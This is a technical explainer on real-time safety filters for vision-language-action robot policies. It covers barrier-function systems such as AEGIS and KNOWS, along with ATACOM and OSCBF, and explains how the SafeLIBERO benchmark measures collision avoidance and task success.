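# Real-time safety filtering of vision-language-action policy outputs

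## What a robot policy outputs and where a safety filter sits

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that maps camera images, the robot's own state and a written instruction directly to robot motion commands. Developers start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Such a model can often carry out an instruction like "put the bowl on the stove" in a room that was not in its training data. But it has no map of free space, and nothing in it rules out a motion that knocks a wine bottle off the table on the way to the stove. A safety filter sits between the model and the robot. While the robot moves, the filter passes safe commands unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. Most filters do not change the model's weights.

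Filters of this sort come from control engineering and are older than VLA models, but combining the two is recent. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented its system, AEGIS, as the first to put a control barrier function (a type of filter explained in the next section) on a VLA model, and most later work dates from 2026. The paper's measurements also show why a filter is needed. In simulated tabletop scenes with an obstacle added, Physical Intelligence's model π0.5, running unfiltered, disturbed the obstacle in more than four episodes out of five.

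### Commands and chunks

Most of the filter papers test on π0.5 and on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm, so the two make a good example. At each call the model receives images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the instruction and the robot's state. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven numbers in each command the model returns: three for the displacement of the end effector (the gripper at the end of the arm), three for its rotation and one to open or close it. Hu and colleagues treat the first six as velocities instead. Because the control step has a fixed length, this changes them only by a constant factor. In their model of the arm, a full-scale command of 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 m/s. At 20 commands per second a control step lasts 50 ms, so one command moves the gripper at most 10 mm along each axis.

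The seven numbers don't determine the position of the elbow, because a lower-level controller turns the gripper command into motion of the arm's seven joints, and those joints can produce the same gripper motion in more than one way. This is a problem when a filter has to keep the forearm from hitting something.

Command formats vary between robots. In *$\pi_{0.5}$*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran the model on two-armed mobile robots using commands of 18 or 19 numbers at 50 Hz. These numbers set target poses for the arms, grippers and torso, and velocities for the wheeled base. The later model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) outputs joint angles and gripper commands. A filter written for gripper displacements needs rework to handle either format.

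Each call to the policy returns an action chunk, which contains the next $H$ commands. $H$ is 10 for the π0.5 version trained on LIBERO, or half a second of motion. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of π0.5, used 50. Chunking helps real-time control mainly by reducing the computation time per command. One call took Park and colleagues 243 ms, nearly five control steps, so a robot that called the model for every command could not run at 20 Hz. Spread over eight commands, the same call takes about 30 ms per command, which fits within the 50 ms control step.

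The execution horizon is the number of commands the robot executes before the next call. It can be smaller than $H$, in which case the robot discards the rest of the chunk. The robot in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) executes all ten commands. The tenth is then based on images at least 450 ms old, or older if the time of the call is included. This does little harm if nothing else on the table moves, but if a hand reaches in just after the call, the rest of the chunk doesn't account for it.

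### Tokens and flow matching

There are two common ways to produce a chunk. In the first, the model represents each action as discrete symbols (tokens) and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. FAST compresses the chunk into fewer tokens, but each token still needs another pass through a large network, which Black and colleagues judged too slow for real-time control. Some models predict all the tokens in parallel, including the OpenVLA-OFT variant used in the *SafeDojo* (2026) experiments.

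The second way is flow matching, which moves random noise towards a plausible chunk in a few learned steps. π0.5 uses both. Its developers first trained it on tokens, because that makes training faster, and then added a smaller "action expert" network that generates continuous commands by flow matching. The public release described in Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)* supports only the flow-matching part.

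Generation starts from a chunk $A^1$ of pure random numbers, ten rows of seven in the LIBERO case if one ignores padding. The network $v_\theta$ takes the current noisy chunk and the observation $o$ (images, instruction, robot state) and returns a direction of change for every entry. The chunk moves a short distance along that direction, and the procedure repeats. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, write this Euler update as

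$$A^{\tau+\Delta\tau} = A^{\tau} + \Delta\tau \, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \Delta\tau = -\tfrac{1}{N},$$

where the flow time $\tau$ runs from 1 (noise) down to 0 (finished actions) and $N$ is usually 10. Each update is one denoising step.

The training procedure explains why this works. Take a demonstrated chunk $A$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and mix them as $A^\tau = \tau\epsilon + (1-\tau)A$. As $\tau$ grows, the mixture changes at the rate $\epsilon - A$, and that rate is what the network learns to output. If it were exactly right at every step, ten steps of $-0.1$ would take the full difference $\epsilon - A$ away from $\epsilon$ and land on $A$. At run time there is no single correct $A$, of course. The network has learned an average over the demonstrated chunks that fit the current mixture, and different starting noise can lead to quite different plans, a difficulty with a section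 of its own below. (Anyone who checks this against the π0 paper should know that it runs time the other way, from 0 to 1, but prints $\epsilon - A$ as the training target. With that update rule the sign has to be the opposite.)

The repeated steps add delay, and *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from recently executed actions instead of noise. The model can limit the delay by encoding the images and instruction once and reusing the result in all ten steps. Denoising is useful for safety filtering because every step produces a complete draft of the chunk, rough at first, that a filter can check and alter. A policy that generates tokens one by one has no complete draft until the last token.

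### What a safety filter computes

Let $x$ stand for the state of the robot and of the objects around it, and let $h(x)$ be a function that is non-negative when the constraint holds. The distance between gripper and obstacle minus a margin would do. The safe set is then

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

Call the policy's own proposal the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$. In its general form the filter's task is to find the closest command that keeps the state in the safe set:

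$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \; \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \in \mathcal{U}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is the set of commands that the filter counts as safe in state $x$. If the nominal action is already in that set, the answer is the nominal action and the filter changes nothing. Barrier filters define $\mathcal{U}(x)$ by limiting how fast $h$ may fall.

Suppose the gripper is 6 mm from the flat side of a milk carton, the filter uses no safety margin, and the policy outputs a move of 10 mm towards the carton and 4 mm sideways. The closest safe command is 6 mm towards the carton and 4 mm sideways. When commands also include rotation, defining "closest" requires choosing how many degrees of turning count as much as a millimetre of displacement. Park and colleagues set this ratio with an explicit weight.

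The carton example also shows the formula's weakness, which is that it contains nothing about the task. If the bowl is behind the carton and the policy keeps outputting "forward", the gripper can get stuck at the margin. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of roughly this type, where the arm needed a longer detour and the policy's short-term goal was itself unsafe. Hu and colleagues report a related failure, in which their filter sometimes pushed the arm into out-of-distribution states, such as higher above the table than in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically.

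Sometimes $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is empty, meaning no safe command exists. In that case, Park and colleagues' filter commands zero motion, while Agarwal's implementation executes the nominal action and logs the event, so it offers no protection.

A filter also needs information that the policy does not output, namely which objects count as obstacles and the position and size of each one. The bowl that the robot is about to grasp must be exempt, or the filter will prevent the robot from completing the task.

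### Where the filter can act

Between the noise and the motors there are four places to put a filter.

| Layer | What the filter changes | How often, for π0.5 on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Inside generation | the unfinished chunk | after each of the ten denoising steps |
| On the chunk | the ten finished commands | once per policy call |
| On each command | one command of seven numbers | every 50 ms |
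| In the joint or torque controller | joint velocities or torques | every 10 ms in the simulations of Wilkinson and colleagues |

The filters in the upper rows can check motion beyond the next command. English and colleagues argue that a filter limited to the next command cannot act until a collision is imminent, and then has to make a large correction that disrupts the policy. Their method extrapolates the gripper's path over the whole chunk and corrects it during denoising, so the remaining denoising steps can adapt the rest of the motion to the correction. This requires access to the model's internals, and between model calls the correction still relies on the obstacle positions used to compute it.

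Wilkinson and colleagues argue, conversely, that a mechanism that acts only on chunks responds too slowly when something enters the workspace, which happens constantly when robots work beside people. Both arguments seem right, since foresight helps in static clutter and fast reaction helps with moving objects. An engineer can install a filter at both levels.

AEGIS, Park and colleagues' system and Agarwal's system all filter each command. A filter is easiest to add at this level because it needs the policy's output and, in principle, no access to its internals. However, a command-level filter controls only the gripper, while the controller below it determines how the rest of the arm, such as the elbow, moves. Park and colleagues protect only the gripper, and note that covering the whole arm would require either modelling that controller or moving the filter below it.

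Agarwal's filter predicts how the wrist and forearm will move by assuming the smallest joint velocities that produce the commanded gripper motion. The prediction is approximate because the simulated controller does not always choose those velocities. Wilkinson and colleagues place the filter lower, at the joint velocities. They connect the commands of a chunk into a continuous path and filter the joint velocities with which the arm follows it, at 150 Hz on a real arm whose policy runs at 10 Hz. The constraint then applies to points all over the arm and on any object in the gripper. They follow a path rather than correct each command separately because separate corrections can add up and take the arm off the policy's plan. Their guarantee still depends on the motors tracking the commanded velocities well.

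OSCBF filters at a still lower level, acting on joint torques. Agarwal tested it against his own filter, but the two methods assume different shapes for the robot, and he warns that the comparison does not show which layer protects better.

In the π0.5 paper of April 2025, Physical Intelligence reports that simple PD controllers on its mobile robots track the model's targets "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection". A PD (proportional-derivative) controller pushes each joint towards its target in proportion to the remaining error and damps the motion. It does not account for obstacles, so if a glass stands between the arm and its target, the arm pushes through the glass. The statement covers only two research platforms from one company, and other developers may well do more. On robots built like these, however, a safety filter would be the first layer of collision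 avoidance.

### SafeLIBERO and its metrics

Nearly all the numbers in this field come from one simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO. The *SafeLIBERO Benchmark Overview* explains that objects in the original LIBERO scenes rarely get in the arm's way, so Hu and colleagues added obstacles: moka pots, storage boxes, milk cartons, wine bottles, mugs and books. They took four tasks from each of LIBERO's four suites. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the item to pick up, Goal varies the instruction, and Long chains two subtasks together. Each of the 16 tasks has two levels. At Level I the obstacle is close to the target object, and at Level II it is further away but blocks the path, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is slight for some tasks. Each of the resulting 32 scenarios has 50 episodes with small changes in object positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

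An episode ends after 300 control steps (15 seconds at 20 Hz), or 550 steps (27.5 seconds) for Long. Hu and colleagues report results in two settings, one that uses all of the policy's motion commands and one in which the gripper only translates. The two sets of results are not interchangeable. All obstacles in the original benchmark are stationary, but Park and colleagues added a Level III with moving obstacles, and Agarwal built a separate set of moving-obstacle conditions on the same scenes.

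The code in Hugging Face's *SafeLIBERO Benchmark* detects collisions by how far the obstacle moves, regardless of contact. It identifies the one obstacle in the workspace, adds up the absolute changes in its x, y and z position since the start, and flags a collision when the sum exceeds 1 mm. A shift of 0.4 mm along each axis is enough, although the obstacle has then moved only 0.7 mm in a straight line. A firm touch that leaves the obstacle in place does not count, nor does knocking over anything else on the table. Pushing the obstacle past the threshold with an object held in the gripper counts as a collision.

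This matters very little for the unfiltered policy. In Agarwal's replays of unfiltered episodes, the median displacement was 148 mm, and more than nine in ten exceeded 10 mm. With a filter active, the remaining collisions are lighter and less certain to be real. In his moving-obstacle tests, 82% of the flagged episodes without a filter included recorded contact between robot and obstacle, against 48% with one. Wilkinson and colleagues found that 89% of the unfiltered policy's recorded collisions were real, but only 41% of those under their filter, because the simulator's simplified collision shapes can extend beyond the visible objects. They therefore count collisions by a corrected rule, and they report that every statistically clear difference also holds under the 1 mm rule. The criterion therefore probably understates how much filters improve on having no filter, while a gap of a few points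 between two good filters is less reliable evidence of a difference.

*DetAug* (2026) omits several SafeLIBERO tasks as infeasible because every way of handling the object demonstrated in its dataset would have hit the obstacle. This looks like a limit of the demonstrations rather than the scenes. In English and colleagues' results, the success and avoidance rates add up to more than 100% in each of the 32 scenarios, so some episodes in every scenario must have both succeeded and avoided the obstacle.

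Hu and colleagues defined three metrics:

- Collision avoidance rate: the share of episodes without a collision. Its complement is the collision rate.
- Task success rate: the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task within the time limit, whether or not it hit something on the way. A collision does not end the episode.
- Execution time steps: the average episode length, with timeouts included.

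The first two metrics can mislead when read separately, since a robot that never moves avoids every collision. Later papers therefore add the safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a collision. The first two metrics don't determine this rate. If collision avoidance and task success are both 70%, safe success can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Agarwal also counts safe failures, episodes in which the robot avoids collisions but doesn't complete the task, because an overcautious filter causes more of them.

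Execution time steps need the most care when compared across papers. English and colleagues report averages as high as 484 steps for a single Object scenario, above the 300-step limit that Hu and colleagues set. Either English and colleagues ran longer episodes or they counted steps differently. Longer episodes would also raise task success.

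## Correcting each action with a barrier constraint

In the milk carton example, the gripper was 6 mm away and the filter let it close all 6 mm in one control step. A barrier filter with the settings described below would let it close 3 mm. It limits how fast the clearance may shrink, and the limit tightens as the clearance gets smaller, so the gripper slows down before it arrives. Barrier filters are the most common kind of safety filter on VLA models. This section focuses on AEGIS, by Hu and colleagues, because most later work either reuses parts of it or compares its results with AEGIS's.

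### From a camera image to a clearance

AEGIS first gives a separate vision-language model the instruction and a camera image, and prompts it to name the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as "red milk carton". The object detector Grounding DINO finds that object in the image, and AEGIS uses depth measurements from two viewpoints to turn it into a cloud of 3D points. It then removes points outside the workspace, then the 20% of points farthest from the cloud's centre, then everything outside the largest remaining cluster.

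Next, AEGIS encloses the points in the smallest ellipsoid that contains them and puts a second ellipsoid of fixed size, 12 by 24 by 22 cm, around the gripper. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) lists spheres and ellipsoids as common shapes for collision barriers, which need a distance that changes smoothly as the robot moves. But ellipsoids fit boxes loosely. The smallest ellipsoid around a box extends √3 times as far along each axis and has 2.7 times the volume, so a carton 7 cm wide needs an ellipsoid about 12 cm wide. The extra space acts as a safety margin, but it also blocks some safe motions. Wilkinson and colleagues object that a single ellipsoid around a concave object can leave the filter with hardly any motions to choose from.

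The distance between two ellipsoids has no simple formula. AEGIS uses a method from Funada, Nishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Collision Avoidance for Ellipsoidal Rigid Bodies with Control Barrier Functions*, who developed it to keep teams of robots apart. Imagine a flat sheet touching the gripper's ellipsoid on the side facing the obstacle. If $n$ is the direction the sheet faces (a vector of length 1), the gap between the sheet and the obstacle's ellipsoid is

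$$h = n^\top (p_{\text{ob}} - p_{\text{ef}}) - r_{\text{ef}}(n) - r_{\text{ob}}(n),$$

where $p_{\text{ob}}$ and $p_{\text{ef}}$ are the centres of the obstacle's and the gripper's ellipsoids, and $r_{\text{ob}}(n)$ and $r_{\text{ef}}(n)$ are their half-widths along $n$. If the centres are 13 cm apart and both half-widths are 6 cm, $h$ is 1 cm.

A badly tilted sheet gives a gap that is too small, never too large, so the filter becomes overcautious but not unsafe. Funada and colleagues proved that the best tilt gives the true distance. AEGIS stores $n$ and keeps turning it towards the best tilt as the robot moves.

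### The constraint and the correction

The barrier constraint is

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, 10 per second in AEGIS. At a clearance of 1 cm the gap may close at no more than 10 cm/s, and at 1 mm at no more than 1 cm/s.

To see why this keeps $h$ from going negative, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

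$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot h + \alpha h\right) \ge 0.$$

The product $e^{\alpha t}h(t)$ never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. A clearance that starts positive can shrink towards zero but cannot cross it. If $h$ is already negative, for example because a new measurement has moved the obstacle's ellipsoid, the same constraint requires the gripper to back out of the ellipsoid.

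The barrier program finds the closest command to the VLA model's own proposal that satisfies the constraint:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{vla}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

As long as $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command, the constraint has the form $a^\top u \ge b$, and one can solve the program by hand. If $u_{\text{vla}}$ satisfies the constraint, it is the answer. If not, the closest allowed command lies on the boundary $a^\top u = b$, and the shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. So $u = u_{\text{vla}} + \lambda a$ for some number $\lambda$, and putting this into $a^\top u = b$ gives $\lambda = (b - a^\top u_{\text{vla}})/\|a\|^2$. Both cases together are

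$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{vla}} + \frac{\max(0,\; b - a^\top u_{\text{vla}})}{\|a\|^2}\, a.$$

In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) solved a larger program that includes a goal term and found a similar formula with more cases.

In the setting where the gripper only translates, Hu and colleagues model its motion as $\dot p = 0.2u$, with $p$ in metres. For a stationary obstacle and a fixed $n$, this gives $\dot h = -0.2\, n^\top u$. The constraint becomes $n^\top u \le 50h$ and the formula reduces to

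$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{vla}} - \max(0,\; n^\top u_{\text{vla}} - 50h)\, n.$$

Suppose the obstacle is straight ahead, so $n = (1, 0, 0)$. If the clearance is 1 cm and the policy outputs $(1, 0.3, 0)$, the limit on forward motion is $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$, and the filter returns $(0.5, 0.3, 0)$. The gripper approaches at 0.1 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, and its sideways motion does not change.

At 2 cm the limit is 1, which is a full-scale command, so with these settings the filter doesn't slow a head-on approach until the last 2 cm. A smaller $\alpha$ would make it act earlier and more gently. With $\alpha = 2$ it would start slowing the gripper at 10 cm, which is a long way on a crowded table.

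AEGIS still runs a numerical solver because the same program determines how to turn $n$. When the policy also commands rotation, the solver can turn the hand as well. The gripper's ellipsoid is half as wide along its short axis as along its long one, so turning the hand can create up to 6 cm of clearance without moving its centre.

### Why a head-on approach ends in a standstill

If the policy outputs $(1, 0, 0)$ at every step, starting 2 cm from the obstacle, the first command moves the gripper 10 mm, the next 5 mm, and the next 2.5 mm. After six steps, or 0.3 seconds, about 0.3 mm of clearance is left and the largest forward command the filter allows is below 0.02, so the arm has effectively stopped. The correction always lies along $n$, so it can remove forward motion but cannot add the sideways motion needed for a detour.

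A command with some sideways motion lets the gripper slide along the obstacle, but doesn't always get it past the obstacle. If the bowl is behind a wide, flat box and the policy always steers straight at the bowl, the sideways part of the command shrinks as the gripper lines up with the bowl. The gripper then stops in front of the box, whichever side it started from.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that barrier programs with a goal term can create unwanted resting points at the edge of the unsafe region, and that these points can be stable, meaning that the system returns to them after a small push. This can happen even in a linear system with one convex obstacle. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) covers a set-up closer to a VLA filter, which adds a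 filter to a controller that would otherwise reach its goal from any starting point. It analyses unwanted resting points, endless loops and trajectories that run off without bound.

Reis et al. and Tan and Dimarogonas propose modified programs that remove some of the unwanted resting points. Both methods need a function that measures how far the system is from its goal, which a VLA model doesn't output.

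It is unclear how much of this applies to VLA models. The theorems assume a fixed goal, but a VLA model receives new images at every call and may output a different motion once the arm has stalled. AEGIS also raised average task success on SafeLIBERO, so most commands there presumably contain enough upward or sideways motion to carry the gripper past the obstacle.

### The discrete form and KNOWS

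Robots receive commands in steps, so some filters replace the rate of change with the change over one step:

$$h(t+1) \ge (1-\gamma)\, h(t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

After $k$ steps, at least $(1-\gamma)^k$ of the original clearance is left. With $\gamma = 1$, the gripper can use up the whole clearance in one step, as in the carton example. AEGIS's $\alpha = 10$ with steps of 0.05 seconds corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$, which is why the clearance halved at each step above.

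KNOWS, the system of Park and colleagues, uses the discrete form. Its function $h$ is written differently but is the same gap between two ellipsoids, with $n$ pointing the other way. The main difference from AEGIS is the number of constraints. AEGIS guards against one named obstacle, while KNOWS treats every tracked object except the current target as an obstacle and gives each its own constraint and $n$.

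The program needs linear constraints, so KNOWS replaces each $h$ by its linear approximation around the current state:

$$\nabla_{p} h_j \cdot \delta p + \nabla_{R} h_j \cdot \delta\theta + \nabla_{n} h_j \cdot \delta n_j \ge -\gamma h_j \quad \text{for every obstacle } j.$$

Here $\delta p$ and $\delta\theta$ are the gripper's displacement and rotation in this step, and $\delta n_j$ is the change in the direction of the $j$-th sheet. The program solves for all of them together, keeping $\delta p$ and $\delta\theta$ close to the policy's command and capping each component of $\delta n_j$ so that the sheets turn gradually. The gripper's open-or-close command goes through unchanged.

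Park and colleagues describe their $h$ as a practical safety margin and not a formal certificate, because it adds together two conditions that the original method keeps separate. This seems too modest, since if $h \ge 0$ for some direction $n$, the ellipsoids have a gap along that direction and a plane can separate them. The linear approximation is a better reason for caution. The true $h$ curves downwards as a function of $n$, so the approximation can overstate the clearance after the plane turns. The cap on $\delta n_j$ keeps this error small but doesn't remove it.

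### When no command satisfies every constraint

For velocity commands and stationary obstacles, standing still is safe as long as no $h$ is negative, because zero motion leaves every $h$ unchanged and so satisfies every constraint. A program like the one in KNOWS can therefore only become infeasible once some $h$ is already negative, for instance because a tracked object has moved into the gripper's ellipsoid or a new measurement has shifted an obstacle's estimated position. The constraints then require the gripper to back out, and the program can be infeasible if two obstacles on opposite sides require it to move in opposite directions.

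Both responses mentioned earlier, stopping the arm (KNOWS) and executing the nominal action (Agarwal's multi-link shield), have drawbacks. Stopping looks like the better default, because a stationary arm won't hit a stationary object. But it doesn't help if the obstacle is moving, and it can be hard to get out of, because the arm stays where it is and the next program may have no solution either. Executing the nominal action avoids a permanent freeze, but it removes the protection when the estimated situation is worst. Agarwal lists safe fallback behaviours as future work.

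Motor limits can also make the filter fail. Wilkinson and colleagues note that avoiding a fast obstacle can require joint velocities beyond what the arm can deliver. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study conflicts between safety constraints and actuator limits, and derive tests for where the program stays solvable. These tests apply only to linear systems, and a seven-joint arm is nonlinear.

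### How much of the arm the constraints cover

A constraint protects only the shape that it describes, and the filters differ a lot here.

| Filter | Command it corrects | Model of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | gripper velocity | one ellipsoid around the gripper |
| KNOWS | gripper displacement | one ellipsoid around the gripper |
| Agarwal's multi-link shield | gripper velocity | five ellipsoids on gripper, wrist and forearm |
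| VLPSA | joint velocities | points all over the arm and on any held object |
| OSCBF | joint velocities or torques | 21 spheres along the arm |

Agarwal extended the AEGIS program by adding one constraint and one direction $n$ for each extra ellipsoid. Three overlapping ellipsoids cover the long forearm link, and the elbow and upper arm have none. To predict how the links move, he includes a matrix $G_k = J_k J_{\text{ee}}^{+}$ in each constraint, where $J_{\text{ee}}^{+}$ converts the gripper command into joint velocities and $J_k$ converts those into motion of the $k$-th ellipsoid.

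He then tested the extra coverage on its own, with the same perception and controller in both conditions and 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes in each. Collisions occurred in 31.31% of episodes with only the gripper covered and in 25.19% with the wrist and forearm covered as well. Task success fell from 65.62% to 61.62%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the reduction in collisions (5.12 of 6.12 percentage points) remained when he raised the displacement that counts as a collision from 1 mm to 10 mm, so it isn't just an effect of the more sensitive criterion.

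The six-point improvement is small compared with what the gripper constraint achieves alone, given that the unfiltered policy collided in 83% of episodes. This is probably partly because the SafeLIBERO scenes mostly test collisions of the end effector, as Wilkinson and colleagues observe. A person reaching past the robot's elbow would be a different test, and the multi-link shield has no constraint there.

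On this benchmark, the object in the gripper seems to matter more than the forearm. A fixed ellipsoid covers only the part of a held bottle that fits inside it. VLPSA instead places its protected points on the surface of a volume that encloses the held object. Wilkinson and colleagues recorded collisions in 23.3% of episodes without those points and 8.8% with them. The two papers count collisions differently, so their improvements are only roughly comparable in size.

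VLPSA also obtains its $h$ differently, by dividing the workspace into small cells, marking the occupied ones and solving Poisson's equation over the free space, with $h = 0$ on every obstacle surface and $h > 0$ elsewhere. The result resembles a rubber sheet pinned down along the obstacles and pushed up from below everywhere else. One function then covers all obstacles, whatever their shape, so the method doesn't need to fit ellipsoids. To protect the arm's surface between the sample points, the method enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of the points.

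### Filtering torques

Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, developed OSCBF, which can filter the torques at the joints. A torque sets an acceleration, not a velocity, so the command doesn't appear in $\dot h$ at all. The usual remedy is to apply the barrier idea twice. Define

$$h_2 = \dot h + \alpha h$$

and require $\dot h_2 \ge -\alpha_2 h_2$, which does contain the torque. This keeps $h_2$ non-negative, and $h_2 \ge 0$ is the original constraint on $\dot h$, so $h$ stays non-negative too, provided that both start that way.

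The filter can no longer stop the arm immediately, because a moving arm needs time to brake. If the clearance $h$ shrinks at the fastest allowed rate, $\dot h = -\alpha h$, the arm must decelerate at $\alpha^2 h$. With $\alpha = 10$ and $h$ at 2 cm, that is 2 m/s². When the motors can't brake that hard, or when many constraints conflict, OSCBF lets the program violate constraints at a large penalty. Morton and Pavone say that this enforces safety in most cases but does not guarantee it.

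OSCBF also defines the "closest" safe action differently. It minimises the change in the accelerations of the gripper and of the arm's posture, so the parts of the motion that don't conflict with a constraint stay near the original. A filter that minimises the change in torque instead can set off needless movement of the gripper or elbow when the arm reaches the edge of the safe set. In simulation, OSCBF handled 168 constraints, including joint limits, workspace boundaries and collisions, at over 1,000 updates per second.

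They argue for filtering torques because velocity filters assume the motors will deliver whatever velocity the filter chooses. In a fast back-and-forth motion with torque limits, the motors couldn't. The velocity filter still kept the robot in the safe set but let it stray from the straight line it was supposed to follow. This loss of accuracy is probably smaller at the AEGIS model's 0.2 m/s.

OSCBF collided far more often than the multi-link shield in Agarwal's tests, but much of the gap comes from the shapes used to model the gripper and the obstacle. OSCBF's spheres stop short of the open fingertips, while the shield's ellipsoids enclose the gripper with a margin. When Agarwal modeled the obstacle for OSCBF as a bounding sphere instead of the tighter ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in one moving-obstacle condition fell from 31.73% to 25.80%, which was no longer significantly different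 from the shield's rate.

### An earlier design without a barrier program

Safety layers for general-purpose robot policies predate AEGIS by about nine months. In March 2025, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues put a method called ATACOM behind such a policy in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, and they followed it in May with a fuller version, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*.

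ATACOM does not search for the closest safe command. It converts the policy's command into motion that respects the constraints by construction. The first step is to turn each inequality into an equality by adding a slack variable, which measures how much room is left. The states and slack variables that satisfy all the equalities form a curved surface. Any motion along the surface keeps the constraints satisfied, and the directions along it at a given point are the null space of the constraints' derivatives. The safe command is

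$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\, a_{\text{policy}},$$

where $s$ is the state and the columns of $B(s)$ span those directions. The term $a_{\text{drift}}$ compensates for motion that the robot would make without any command, and $a_{\text{err}}$ pulls the state back after a violation, for example when something has bumped the arm.

Unlike a barrier program, which leaves safe commands unchanged, $B$ acts on every command. Tölle and colleagues choose $B$ to preserve as much of the original action as possible, so that the policy needs no retraining. The layer updates its terms at 60 Hz, while the policy in their experiments supplied actions at 15 Hz.

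The method needs a model of how the robot moves and a formula for every constraint. On a real Franka arm running π0, the constraints kept spheres on the arm inside the workspace, off the table and away from boxes around the obstacles. The filtered policy avoided collisions throughout, while the unfiltered one often hit the table or knocked obstacles over. Filtering also raised the success rate in the task with the fewest obstacles, because the table constraint stopped the gripper from pressing into the table and spoiling its grasp. The researchers drew the boxes themselves, so the experiment tests the control method but provides little evidence about perception.

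In simulated air hockey, a much faster task, the layer also kept the mallet on the table surface and the joints within their limits when used with a policy called Octo. Without the layer, Octo violated these constraints heavily, even though all its training demonstrations had been safe.

### AEGIS's guarantee and the collisions that remain

Hu and colleagues prove that, under AEGIS, no part of the end effector will collide with the obstacle if the system picks out the right obstacle, cleans the point cloud precisely, and encloses both the obstacle and the end effector completely in their ellipsoids. The gap $h$ is a valid barrier function that starts out positive, and the constraint keeps it non-negative, so the ellipsoids and the objects inside them never overlap.

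The proof also relies on conditions not listed in the theorem. Agarwal lists them for his extension: the obstacle stands still, the robot's state is known exactly, and the arm carries out the commands continuously and as modelled. He concludes that the reduction in collisions on the running system is empirical, not guaranteed. The same is true of AEGIS, which still had a collision in 22% of episodes with translation only and in 31% with all motion commands.

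Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception rather than the control logic. The detector may find the wrong object or misplace the right one. The cleaning step may also cut off part of the obstacle, because it drops the farthest 20% of points to remove stray measurements. On a wine bottle, this can remove the top of the neck, and then the ellipsoid may not enclose the bottle as the theorem requires. Position errors are also large. In Agarwal's similar pipeline, the median error in the fitted ellipsoid's centre was 20.8 mm, about the same as the distance at which the filter starts to correct a full-speed approach. The loose fit of the ellipsoids seems to compensate for much of this error, since shifting the ellipsoid by 25 mm still left 92% of the reduction in collisions.

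Perception can't fully explain the collisions. When Agarwal gave his filter the exact shape and motion of the obstacle, collisions still occurred in 21.94% of episodes when it covered only the gripper, and in 14.44% when it also covered the wrist and forearm. Leaving those links unmodelled therefore accounts for 7.5 percentage points. The remaining collisions must have other causes, which could include held objects and the uncovered upper arm.

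Another possible cause is that the robot holds each command for 50 ms, but the constraint applies only at the instant the filter computes it. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) adds a margin that grows with the holding time, so the robot has to stop approaching the boundary before it gets there. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows small violations and shows that the state stays within a slightly enlarged set if sampling is fast enough.

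*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a term $\delta$ to the discrete condition:

$$h(t+1) - h(t) \ge -\gamma h(t) + \delta.$$

For a clearance, $\delta$ must be at least the distance the gripper can cover in one step, which is 10 mm for a full-scale command along one axis. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a head-on approach would then end $\delta/\gamma = 20$ mm from the obstacle, a considerable drawback in cluttered scenes. The AEGIS and KNOWS programs don't include this term.

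Holding a command between updates may not matter much when the gripper only translates and $n$ stays fixed, because $h$ then changes in exact proportion to the gripper's displacement. At $\alpha = 10$, holding a command for 50 ms uses up at most half the clearance, and the command could overshoot only if $\alpha$ were above 20. This proportionality no longer applies when the gripper rotates or obstacles move, so holding matters more in those cases.

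The controller beneath the filter is a more serious concern. AEGIS assumes that the gripper moves at exactly 0.2 times the command, but the arm can lag or overshoot under this controller. Park and colleagues treat the controller as a black box and say that their safety condition holds on the real arm only to within the controller's tracking error, which they did not analyse. The approximation in $G_k$ adds further error for the forearm.

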